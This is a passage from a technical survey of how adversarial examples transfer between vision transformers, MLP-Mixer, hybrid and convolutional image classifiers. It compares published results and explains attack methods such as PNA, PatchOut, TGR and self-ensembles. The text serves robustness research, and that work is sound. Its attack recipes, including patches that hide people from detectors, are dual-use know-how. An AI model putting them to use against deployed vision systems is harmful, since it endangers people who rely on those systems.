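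Misalignment also does not stop an attacker who can optimize the patch in its new position. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compared 16-pixel patches that each covered one of the transformer's squares with patches centred on the corner where four squares meet. The aligned patches raised DeiT-S's loss more on average, but after full optimization both kinds reduced its accuracy to zero. The grid therefore affects the appearance of a successful patch more than whether an attacker can find one.

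*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023; not the Shao who led the 2021 frequency tests) describes patches that work without being aligned with the transformer's grid of squares. The method trained a small network to produce one patch for all images while placing it at random positions. Patches 80 pixels wide made ViT-B/16 output the attacker's label 97.1% of the time, but 48-pixel patches succeeded only 6.7% of the time. An 80-pixel patch completely covers at least 16 squares wherever it lands, while a 48-pixel patch may completely cover only four.

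Moving the grid makes little difference on ordinary photographs. Ercan ran an unchanged transformer four times on street scenes, moving the grid by half a square in each direction, and averaged the results. A standard score for labelling every pixel rose from 52.90 to 53.53, while averaging over ordinary small shifts gave 53.22. The grid's position therefore seems to matter much more for finely tuned perturbations than for natural image content.

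None of these experiments tests whether the grid limits transfer between models. To test this, researchers could make an adversarial example on one transformer, shift the image and its perturbation together by eight pixels, and try it on another transformer and a ResNet. If the grid matters, the transfer rate should fall more on the second transformer than on the ResNet.

### Changing the patch size or the overlap

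Mahmood and colleagues tested two transformers that differ mainly in patch size, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. On CIFAR-10, 60.8% of the examples made on ViT-B/32 fooled BiT-50, compared with 43.4% of those made on ViT-B/16. The table averages transfer rates across all four convolutional networks (two BiT models and two small ResNets).

| Transformer | CIFAR-10: to convolutional | CIFAR-10: from convolutional | CIFAR-100: to convolutional | CIFAR-100: from convolutional |
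|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 40.3 | 6.6 | 37.6 | 21.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.1 | 12.1 | 27.2 | 27.7 |

With larger patches, the transformer was a better source of adversarial examples and a harder target in all eight pairings. The grid explanation predicts that it would be a harder target, but not that it would be a better source. A 32-pixel square has 3,072 values, so random signs weaken a perturbation by a factor of about 55, compared with about 28 for a 16-pixel square.

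Changing the patch size also changes the number of tokens. At a given image size, ViT-B/32 has a quarter as many as ViT-B/16. It may also rely on coarser features, which would fit the frequency explanation too. A different grid doesn't prevent transfer, either. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32's examples fooled ViT-B/16 84.1% of the time, and ViT-B/16's examples fooled ViT-B/32 57.1% of the time. Both rates are far above those from convolutional networks to either transformer. However, every line in the 32-pixel grid is also a line in the 16-pixel grid, so the two grids were only mildly mismatched.

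Overlapping tokens should make a transformer respond more like a convolutional network. That may be why T2T-7, which builds its tokens from overlapping regions, was so easy to fool in the tests by Naseer and colleagues, though its small size could also be the reason.

Croce and Hein made the opposite change, giving a ResNet-50 a first layer with non-overlapping filters. After adversarial training, this more than doubled the network's accuracy under attacks with a limited L2 norm, from 16.7% to 35.4%. But under attacks with a limit on each pixel, the kind used in most transfer studies, accuracy fell slightly, from 28.1% to 27.4%. These were direct attacks, so the filters' effect on transfer is still unknown.

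### Blurring perturbations made on transformers

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a sharper comparison with the frequency explanation. Wei and colleagues made adversarial examples on four transformer-based models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, using only images that every model classified correctly. The attacks included plain I-FGSM and TI, which blurs the gradient. The table gives average transfer rates in percent.

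| Attack | Eight transformer-based targets | Four convolutional targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| TI | 20.9 | 20.8 |

Blurring lowered transfer to every transformer-based target and raised it to every convolutional one, and the average cross-family gap almost disappeared. If transformers mainly used coarse detail and convolutional networks mainly used fine detail, blurring should have had the opposite effect. The result is easier to explain if blurring removed detail that depended on the patch grid.

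The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer to LeViT-256, a hybrid with convolutional layers before its attention blocks, fell by a third. Together with the blurring results in *Season*, this experiment suggests that the fine detail in a perturbation mostly helps it fool models from the source model's own family, though Swin-T was an exception in *Season*.

TI blurs the gradient to approximate averaging it over shifted copies of the image. This approximation works only when shifting the image shifts the gradient in the same way, which is roughly true of convolutional networks but not of transformers. The experiment therefore provides evidence about blurring rather than alignment.

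### How self-attention can spread a small change

Gu and colleagues found that repainting a single 16-pixel square fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6% of the time. They attributed the difference to self-attention. Token i gives token j the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

where Z_ij is a score that the network computes from the two tokens, and T is normally 1. If an attack makes one token's scores very high, that token can take most of the weight everywhere in the image. Raising T evens out the weights, and it made the transformers harder to fool with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

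The networks' gradients also support this account. The adversarial patch covered 0.5% of the image, but it contained the pixel with the largest gradient in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50. Swin transformers also use patch tokens but limit attention to small windows, and they were about as hard to fool as convolutional networks. This suggests that the weakness comes from attention across the whole image rather than from the patch grid.

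A convolutional network has no attention weights, so an attack that follows its gradient cannot directly find this weakness. Conversely, a perturbation that works by redirecting attention cannot work that way on a convolutional network. Both effects would reduce transfer between families. Attention patterns can also be specific to one transformer, which would fit the finding by Wei and colleagues that attacks on ViT-B/16 transfer better when they ignore gradients through the attention weights.

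Stronger attacks make the difference in direct vulnerability much smaller. Croce and Hein chose the best position for each patch and cut accuracy to 0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. XCiT-S, a transformer with convolutional layers, kept 4.1% accuracy. Bai and colleagues had used textured patches and found ResNet-50 easier to fool than DeiT-S. Results from adversarial patches therefore do not show that either family is generally weaker.

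### Adversarial patches made for other models

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vision Transformers* that adversarial patches designed for convolutional networks transferred to transformers. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to decide whether an image contained a person, and measured how often a patch made each model miss the person. The success rates were 40.04% and 66.40% for two models from Google, 99.97% for Meta's DINO, and 65.17% for Meta's DINOv3.

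Cools and colleagues adapted a technique for fooling convolutional person detectors, but they seem to have optimized new patches on each transformer, listing between 3,024 and 5,328 optimization steps for each. The experiment therefore shows that the technique works on transformers, but it provides little evidence about whether a patch made on a convolutional network would fool one.

The success rates may also be too high. The patches were 30% to 60% of the size of the image, so they may simply have hidden the person, and Cools and colleagues did not compare them with random patches. The rates also include people whom the models missed anyway. In one of the paper's tables, DINOv3 missed 31% of people without a patch, though another table gives it much higher accuracy. All four models use 16-pixel squares, so the size of the squares cannot explain the 60-point spread. Cools and colleagues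 suggest that the models' pretraining explains it.

When researchers test finished patches on other models, the patches usually fail, even within a family. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, no 16-pixel patch fooled another model more than 2.2% of the time. A shared grid is not enough for a small patch to transfer, since DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny have the same grid and the rates between them were only 1.8% and 0.1%.

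Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues found the same in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), using models that label every pixel in a street scene. They made 200-pixel patches on six convolutional networks and a transformer called SegFormer. SegFormer's own patch cut its score from 0.81 to 0.45, but no patch from a convolutional network lowered it below 0.80. Patches also failed to transfer between convolutional networks, including three sizes of the same design, so their failure on SegFormer is not evidence of a gap between the two families.

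*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found stronger transfer between robot-control models and other models that shared their components. The target, OpenVLA, completed 68.75% of its tasks without an attack. Patches made on the model it was developed from, which has the same visual encoder, cut this to between 33% and 41%. Patches from a model that shared only its language component cut it to about 44%, while patches from a model that shared neither component were little more effective than random ones.

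## MLP-Mixer and hybrid networks as test cases

ResNets and vision transformers differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference limits transfer. MLP-Mixer, hybrid networks and ConvNeXt each differ from ResNets in only some of these ways, so testing them helps to identify which differences matter.

### How the intermediate designs work

MLP-Mixer starts with the same patch embedding as a vision transformer. The 196 patch tokens form the rows of a matrix X, and each column, or channel, holds one of the numbers that make up a token. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer*, describe the two steps that each layer then takes, token mixing and channel mixing:

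$$U = X + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 N(X)),\qquad Y = U + \sigma(N(U)\,W_3)\,W_4$$

N rescales each token, σ is the GELU activation function, and the four matrices W are learned. Token mixing combines the values of one channel across all 196 patches, while channel mixing combines the values within one patch.

Like self-attention, token mixing can connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer, but its weights stay the same for every image. Mixer also has separate weights for each patch position, so it lacks the shift invariance of a convolutional network.

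| Design | What the first layers do | How distant regions exchange information |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Cut out separate 16-pixel squares | Self-attention across the image |
| MLP-Mixer | Cut out separate 16-pixel squares | Fixed weights across the image |
| Transformer with a ResNet stem | Apply a ResNet and use its output as tokens | Self-attention across the image |
| Token-to-token (T2T) transformer | Merge neighbouring, overlapping regions in stages | Self-attention across the image |
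| Swin | Cut out separate 4-pixel squares | Self-attention within small windows that shift between layers |
| ConvNeXt | Cut out separate 4-pixel squares | Convolution with larger filters than a ResNet's |

If the patch grid limits transfer, adversarial examples should transfer fairly easily between Mixer and the transformers. If perturbations made on transformers work mainly by redirecting attention, they should fail on Mixer.

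### Mixer as a third party

Benz and colleagues included two Mixers in their transfer grid. Mixer-B/16 misclassified 13.8% of the unaltered images, so its reported transfer rates as a target look too high. The table shows transfer rates in percent after the same correction for clean errors as before.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 82.9 | 40.6 | 26.6 |
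| ViT-L/16 | 90.0 | – | 37.0 | 25.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 27.1 | 16.3 | – | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 16.9 | – |

Adversarial examples made on Mixer fooled ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 equally often, which suggests that the transformer was no harder to fool than the convolutional network. But examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled Mixer 40.6% of the time, while those made on ResNet-50 fooled it only 16.9% of the time. Taken at face value, these results mean that the whole 17-point asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 arises because examples made on the transformer transfer better.

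That conclusion depends on which models represent each family. Mixer-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 only 16.3% of the time, so this larger transformer was a harder target than ResNet-50. But Mixer-B/16 fooled the ResNet-50 pretrained on hashtagged photographs 17.4% of the time, so that ResNet was a harder target than ViT-B/16.

The conclusion also assumes that Mixer is equally unlike both families. Suppose instead that the penalty for transfer between Mixer and the transformer is k points smaller than the penalty between Mixer and the ResNet. With s for source strength and v for vulnerability as a target, the simple sum used earlier gives

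$$s_T - s_C = (40.6-16.9)-k = 23.7-k$$

$$v_C - v_T = (26.9-27.1)+k = k-0.2$$

The asymmetry comes entirely from source strength if k is zero, and equally from source strength and target resistance if k is 12. The two lines always add up to 23.5 points, but the measured asymmetry is 17.3, so the sum is only a rough guide.

The same grid gives an estimate of k. Averaged over both directions, transfer between Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 was 12 points higher than between Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50. About 4 of those points reflect the higher transfer rates of transformers in general, judging by how often the two transformers fooled each other compared with the two plain ResNets. That leaves k at about 8, which would make ViT-B/16 about 16 points better as a source and 8 points harder as a target. The 16-point source estimate is close to the 17 points calculated earlier for DeiT-B from different models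 and a different attack. But within-family rates are close to their ceiling, so k could easily be off by several points.

Other results also suggest that Mixer is closer to transformers. Benz and colleagues found that the image categories on which ViTs best withstood direct attacks were largely the same for Mixers. In *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that examples made on transformers fooled Mixer-B/16 and ResMLP, a similar network, much more often than they fooled two ResNets. They attributed this to the small fully connected networks that transformers and Mixer-like networks both contain. They made examples only on transformers, so their result could simply mean that Mixer-like networks are easy to fool. The grid from Benz and colleagues makes that less likely, because examples made on any of their four ResNets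 fooled Mixer-B/16 no more than 18% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well adversarial examples transfer from Mixer, using a perturbation budget of 16, 50 steps and 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. The momentum attack on Mixer-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 9.6% of the time and ViT-B/16 8.7% of the time. The same attack on a Mixer variant with a different kind of fully connected layer fooled them 15.3% and 15.5% of the time. These rates are all well below the 27% from Benz and colleagues, perhaps because images that so many models classify correctly are unusually easy. Still, the two targets were again about equally hard to fool. The main exception was PGD on Mixer-B/16, which fooled ResNet-50 2.6% of the time and ViT-B/16 9.6% of the time.

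### An asymmetry without attention

Mixer has no attention, yet it shows the usual asymmetry with ResNets. After correction, the two Mixers were better sources than the ResNets in all eight pairings that Benz and colleagues tested, by an average of 7 points, compared with 18.5 points for the transformers. Without the correction, the ResNet would be the better source in four of the eight Mixer pairings, mainly because Mixer-L/16 misclassified 20% of the unaltered images.

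Mixer and the transformers share a patch grid, and adversarial examples transfer between them more often than between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. But transfer between the two transformers succeeded at least 80% of the time in each direction, far more often than transfer between either one and Mixer. The shared grid therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference. Attention may account for some of the rest, but perturbations made on ViT-B/16 don't depend on it entirely, since they fooled Mixer more often than they fooled ResNet-50.

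Mixer also gives little support to the idea that shift invariance makes convolutional networks easy to fool. It lacks shift invariance, but the Boundary Attack needed a change with an L2 norm of 1.97 to fool Mixer-B/16, barely more than for ResNet-50 and about half as much as for ViT-B/16.

### Sensitivity to fine detail

When Shao and colleagues filtered their attacks by frequency, the intermediate designs behaved much more like ResNets than like transformers. The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.01.

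| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 |

With high frequencies only, the plain ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d 3.3%. The filtered results for the Mixer and ConvNeXt may exaggerate their sensitivity, because both models' accuracies under the unfiltered attack match those that Shao and colleagues reported elsewhere for the stronger AutoAttack rather than for PGD. Still, when Benz and colleagues removed fine detail from ordinary photographs, the Mixers also lost accuracy in a pattern closer to that of convolutional networks than to that of transformers.

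Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked hybrids and other models directly with PGD at a budget of 4/255, then saved the altered images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail. Before compression, every model misclassified at least 98% of the images. After compression, the error rate was 90.2% for ViT-B/16, 57.5% for a transformer with a ResNet stem, 25.0% for T2T-ViT-14 and 27.9% for ResNet-50. Perturbations made on the hybrids therefore depended more on fine detail than those made on the plain transformer. The pattern does not hold for all convolutional networks, since VGG16 still misclassified 73.8%.

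Adversarial examples transfer more easily between Mixer and transformers than between Mixer and ResNets. The reverse would be expected if sensitivity to fine detail determined transfer. Frequency may still affect transfer, but a model's response to fine detail is a poor predictor of which other models its adversarial examples will fool.

### A transformer with a ResNet stem

Mahmood and colleagues tested a hybrid of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer in both directions on CIFAR-10. The table gives transfer rates in percent.

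| Other network | From the hybrid | To the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.1 | 22.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 51.5 | 30.3 |
| BiT-50 | 61.0 | 4.7 |
| BiT-101x3 | 58.0 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-56 | 26.7 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-164 | 29.0 | 9.7 |

The hybrid was the better source in all seven pairings, including those with transformers. Its examples fooled the four convolutional networks 43.7% of the time on average, compared with 40.3% for ViT-B/32 and 29.1% for ViT-B/16. This may be because its gradient passes through both convolution and attention, so the perturbation has to disturb features that both families use.

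The conclusions we can draw about patches from these results depend on which part of the hybrid comes first. Mahmood and colleagues describe the hybrid as self-attention layers with a ResNet on top. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the ResNet first in the original vision transformer paper and fed its output to the transformer. Shao and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues also describe the hybrid that way. Mahmood and colleagues took their transformer designs from the original paper, so their description is probably a mistake.

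If the ResNet does come first, the hybrid is strong evidence against two explanations of why transformers are hard targets. The hybrid does not cut the raw pixels into 16-pixel squares, and the ImageNet version that Shao and colleagues tested was very sensitive to fine detail. If those explanations were right, examples made on convolutional networks should have fooled it easily, but they succeeded less than 10% of the time, about as rarely as on plain transformers. The resistance seems to come from later in the network or from training.

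The BiT networks were weak sources in general, which partly explains the 4.7% and 7.2%. But adversarial examples from ResNet-56 fooled the hybrid only 9.7% of the time, compared with 22.5% for BiT-50. Large-scale pretraining is also unlikely to explain that difference, because both models had it.

On CIFAR-100, the asymmetry between the hybrid and BiT-50 remained large: adversarial examples made on the hybrid fooled BiT-50 64.1% of the time, while those made on BiT-50 fooled the hybrid 18.2% of the time. The asymmetry reversed with the two small ResNets, as it did for the plain transformers. For instance, the hybrid's examples fooled ResNet-56 11.0% of the time, while ResNet-56's examples fooled the hybrid 22.7% of the time.

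### Token-to-token transformers, Swin and ConvNeXt

Other hybrids are easier targets. The clearest case was the small token-to-token model that Naseer and colleagues tested, and in *Season*, ResNet-50's examples fooled Swin-T more often than they fooled ViT-B/16. Hybrids are similarly weak against direct attacks. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Shao and colleagues measured at a budget of 0.001.

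| Model | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem | 45.5 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 37.1 | 12.9 |
| Swin-S | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 28.2 | 13.2 |

All the intermediate designs look fairly close to ViT-B/16 under PGD, but AutoAttack brings ConvNeXt, T2T-ViT-14 and Swin down to about the level of the ResNet, while Mixer and the hybrid with a ResNet stem keep more of their resistance. That ranking fits the transfer results for token-to-token models, Swin and the ResNet-stem hybrid better than sensitivity to fine detail does, although the comparison covers only a handful of models and mixes CIFAR-10 with ImageNet.

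ConvNeXt would be a particularly useful model to test for transfer in both directions because it has GELU and separate patches but no attention. If the asymmetry between ConvNeXt and ResNets were as large as the one between transformers and ResNets, attention could not be its main cause.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, three hybrids (Swin, ConViT and DeiT) scored between the ViT and the ResNets. ConViT is a transformer whose attention starts out behaving somewhat like convolution. Li and colleagues concluded that the transformer architecture itself makes a model a stronger source and a harder target, and that hybrids have less of both advantages.

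DeiT does not fit that conclusion well. Li and colleagues classed it as a hybrid because it can learn from a convolutional network's predictions during training, but it has no convolutional layers and has the same number of parameters (86.6 million) as the ViT in the same experiment. Any difference between their scores almost certainly came from training rather than architecture. The ResNet-stem hybrid from Mahmood and colleagues is another counterexample because it was a better source than any of the plain transformers.

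### Adversarial examples made without gradients

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested whether the asymmetry depends on gradients. They used two attacks that query the source model without computing its gradient. The Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, and RayS searches for a small change that produces a wrong label. The sources and targets were seven plain or hybrid transformers and three convolutional networks.

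Adversarial examples transferred much better from the transformers and hybrids to convolutional networks than in the other direction. The asymmetry therefore cannot come only from how gradients flow through attention or convolution. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggested that these perturbations mostly disturb local features, to which transformers are less sensitive. That would make convolutional networks easier targets.

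The source models may also have affected how strong the examples were. Query attacks normally stop soon after the source makes a mistake, so they develop the perturbation further when the source is harder to fool. RayS, for instance, needed more visible changes to fool the hybrids. Some of the apparently better transfer from transformers could therefore be a side effect of their resistance to direct attack. Running every attack for the same number of queries and to the same final perturbation size would remove this problem.

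### An attack designed for Mixer

Lyu and colleagues thought that plain attacks on Mixer overfit, because they rely too heavily on the exact way one model mixes its tokens and channels. Their Maxwell's demon attack (MA) disrupts this mixing at random. Before layer i processes its input I_i, the attack multiplies it by a mask:

$$I_i' = I_i \odot M_i$$

In 70% of cases, each entry of the mask M_i is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. In the remaining cases, every entry is 1. On average the attack removes about 14% of the values, and a different set each time, so a perturbation gains little from step to step unless it works through many combinations of values. The table gives transfer rates in percent for the momentum attack on Mixer-B/16.

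| Target | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 21.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| DeiT-B | 12.3 | 38.7 |
| ResMLP-36 | 21.5 | 52.2 |

Masking more than doubled the rates on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and left them almost equal. The plain attack had understated Mixer's strength as a source about equally for both targets. The rates on the two transformers differed much more than those on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, which is another reason not to generalize from one model to its whole family.

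The gains varied with the source model. With Mixer-L/16 as the source, masking raised the momentum attack's transfer rate to ViT-B/16 only from 4.9% to 6.2%. The largest gain in the main results was 38 percentage points, for attacks transferred from Mixer-L/16 to ResMLP-36, when Lyu and colleagues combined masking with random changes to the input image. They chose the masking probabilities using transfer rates on the target models, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

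They also combined masking with two techniques that Naseer and colleagues had developed for transformers, which use the output of every layer instead of only the last. With these additions, Mixer-B/16's examples fooled VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 more often than examples made on DenseNet-201, even though DenseNet-201 is convolutional like both targets. A well-chosen attack can therefore outweigh the disadvantage of making examples on a different family of network from the target. The result does not make Mixer a better source in general, because the masking attack was designed for Mixer and DenseNet-201 did not get an equivalent. Wei and colleagues reached a similar view from attacks on transformers, arguing that the features of transformers and convolutional networks may differ less than people suspect.

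### Universal perturbations

Benz and colleagues made universal perturbations, each a single pattern with a budget of 10/255. Every pattern fooled both Mixers on more than 95% of images, whichever model it came from. The ResNet-50 pattern fooled Mixer-B/16 on 95.4% of images, and the ViT-B/16 pattern fooled it on 95.7%.

These rates are strange because an attack tailored to each image should not do so much worse than a single weaker pattern. Perturbations computed separately for each image on ResNet-50, with a larger budget of 16/255, fooled Mixer-B/16 only 28.4% of the time before correction. Mixer-B/16 is not unusually fragile in general, either. It was 47.0% accurate on photographs with ordinary damage such as noise, blur and snow, compared with 39.2% for ResNet-50.

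Benz and colleagues had no clear explanation. Mixer's fixed weights for each position may make it vulnerable to a pattern that stays in the same place, since the pattern has a similar effect on every image. That might explain why patterns made on Mixer work so well, but it is less clear why patterns made on ResNets should work equally well. The nearly identical rates from every source could also result from a measurement problem. Testing random patterns of the same size would be a simple check.

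After correction, a universal pattern made on Mixer-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 25.4% of the time, ViT-B/16 8.0% and ViT-L/16 4.7%. In the third-party test, which used perturbations made for individual images, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 had been equally easy for Mixer to fool. The share of the asymmetry that comes from resistant targets therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as on the models.

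## Stronger attacks made on transformers

Plain attacks may understate how well adversarial examples made on transformers can transfer. Naseer and colleagues changed the attack and kept the transformer's weights fixed to find out whether poor transfer comes from the transformer's features or from the attack.

### Attacking every block

A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each one updates the class token, the extra token that gathers information for the label. Normally the final classifier g reads the class token only after the last block. But the token has the same length after every block, so g can also read the earlier versions. If f_1 to f_n are the blocks, this gives n classifiers in one network:

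$$F_k(x)=g\big(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,n$$

Naseer and colleagues call this a self-ensemble. The attack adds up the losses of all n classifiers:

$$\max_{x'}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} J\big(F_k(x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The paper's formula counts how many of the classifiers are wrong, but a count has no useful gradient, so in practice the attack follows the gradient of a joint loss. To succeed, a perturbation now has to disturb features in the middle of the network as well as the last block, and those middle features are probably less specific to one model.

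The early classifiers are very inaccurate because training fitted g only to the last class token. In the DeiT models, the classifiers from the first six blocks had almost zero accuracy. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small token refinement module after each block. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, passes them through a convolutional block and averages the result into one vector. It passes the class token through a separate linear layer and adds the two together. They froze the original transformer and trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet. This took less than a day on one graphics processor and raised the average accuracy of DeiT-B's classifiers by 16.7 points.

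The table gives transfer rates from DeiT-B, in percent. "Input diversity" means that the attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient.

| Attack on DeiT-B | ResNet-152, momentum | ResNet-152, input diversity | ViT-L, momentum | ViT-L, input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 44.7 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Self-ensemble | 54.3 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
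| Self-ensemble with refinement | 70.2 | 84.9 | 81.3 | 78.9 |

With the new attack, adversarial examples also transferred better when they were made on larger models. With momentum alone, examples made on all three sizes of DeiT fooled ResNet-152 about 45% of the time. With refinement, the rates were 54.0% for the smallest, 61.7% for the middle one and 70.2% for the largest. Larger transformers evidently contain features that help transfer but that the ordinary attack didn't use.

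But refinement is weaker evidence for this than the self-ensemble, because it changes the source model. It requires the ImageNet training set and adds a convolutional block at every level of a network that had none. Some of the gain on ResNet-152 may come from these new layers. The self-ensemble alone adds no weights, and it accounts for 9.6 of the 25.5 points gained with momentum and 19.2 of the 25.8 gained with input diversity.

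The gain does not depend on attention. Naseer and colleagues also refined MLP-Mixer, using the average of its patch tokens in place of a class token, and the success rate of the momentum attack on ResNet-152 rose from 32.7% to 55.3%. The method does need a usable class token at many levels. Wei and colleagues tried the self-ensemble without refinement on four transformer-based sources, some of which have few such tokens. Its average success rate on four convolutional targets was 15.0%, compared with 14.2% for I-FGSM.

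### Ignoring the gradient through attention

Wei and colleagues looked for the problem inside the attention mechanism. Let Z be the matrix of tokens entering one attention head. The head computes attention weights A and uses them to mix the tokens' values:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{ZW^Q(ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad Z'=A\,Z\,W^V$$

W^Q, W^K and W^V are learned matrices, and D_h is the width of the head. Z appears twice in the output, once in the values and once inside A, so a small change dZ has two effects:

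$$dZ' = A\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dA)\,Z\,W^V$$

The first term is the change in what the tokens contain, with the mixture held fixed, and the second is the change in the mixture. Wei and colleagues' Pay No Attention (PNA) method sets dA to zero when computing the gradient. The network still uses its attention weights to process the image, but the gradient calculation treats them as constants, so the attack is no longer optimized to redirect attention. Wei and colleagues argue that redirecting attention exploits details of one particular model.

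To test this, they split ViT-B/16's 12 blocks into three groups of four and tried every combination of keeping and dropping the attention gradients. Transfer to other transformers fell as they kept more of these gradients, from 42.5% with none to 29.9% with all.

Their second method, PatchOut, chooses 130 of the 196 squares at random at each step and applies the perturbation only there:

$$\max_\delta\ J\big(f(x+M\odot\delta),y\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

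The mask M is 1 inside the chosen squares and 0 elsewhere. Because the chosen squares change at every step, a perturbation gains little from patterns that work only when all the squares are present. The last term, with λ = 0.1, rewards larger perturbations within the budget. This term is not specific to transformers, but it contributes a good deal to the results. The table gives average transfer rates from ViT-B/16, in percent.

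| Added to I-FGSM | Transformer targets | Convolutional targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| Size term | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 |
| PatchOut and size term | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 |

PNA is the most useful single component. It raises the rate on transformers by 12.6 points if the starting rate is 29.9%, as given in the paper's text, or by 15.5 points if it is 27.0%, as given in the paper's table.

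The rise from 10.6% to 36.2% on convolutional networks also overstates the improvement over the usual plain attack, because the 10.6% baseline does not use momentum. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) followed the same protocol, with the same source and four convolutional targets, but built every attack on momentum. Momentum alone averaged 29.0%, adding PNA raised this to 38.8%, and adding PatchOut raised it to 42.6%. The images may have differed, but this gain of about 14 points over momentum alone is a better estimate of the improvement than 26.

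### Taming extreme gradients

Zhang and colleagues kept the attention gradient but removed its extreme values. Their method, token gradient regularization (TGR), modifies the gradient as it passes backwards through each block. It finds the tokens with the largest and smallest gradients in each channel and sets those entries to zero. Each entry in an attention map links two tokens, so there it zeroes the extreme entry's whole row and column. It also scales down the remaining gradients, to a quarter of their size in the attention maps and fully connected layers. The idea is that very large values reflect quirks of the source model and would otherwise dominate the perturbation.

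With TGR, the transfer rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-v2-152 rose from 29.4% to 43.3%. Most of the benefit came from regularizing the attention maps. Doing only that raised the average transfer rate to convolutional targets from 29.0% to 38.1%, while regularizing only the fully connected layers raised it to 30.0%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance in the gradients, which fell from 38.7 to 4.4 on average. But variance tuning, an older attack that works on any source model, left the variance at 19.1 and still reached 42.6% on ResNet-v2-152 from ViT-B/16, less than a point below TGR, which was designed for transformers. The gap was much larger from PiT-B, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens between stages. TGR reached 64.8% from that source on the same target, and variance tuning reached 43.4%.

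Setting a large gradient to zero may also throw away useful information. In 2024, Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, proposed shrinking it instead. Their adaptive token tuning multiplies the largest token gradient in layer l by

$$\gamma+\lambda\left(1-\sqrt{\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the variance of the token gradients in a layer, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. The method also blocks attention gradients entirely in the deeper layers and weakens them in the shallower ones. From ViT-B/16 to ResNet-v2-152 it reached 51.5%.

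The adaptive part of the formula can't have much effect. If the variance in one layer is twice that in the next, the multiplier changes only from 0.5 to 0.496. The improvement over TGR more likely comes from halving the extreme values instead of deleting them, and from blocking attention in the deeper layers. Ming and colleagues found that smoother variance did not always mean better transfer, and they acknowledge that no theory connects the two.

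### Changing how the source processes the image

PNA and TGR edit only the gradient. Several attacks from 2025 also change the forward pass, so that the source model behaves like a slightly different model at every step.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, scramble the attention maps in selected blocks:

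$$A'=\mathrm{softmax}(A\odot M),\qquad M_{ij}\sim U(1-d,\,1+d)$$

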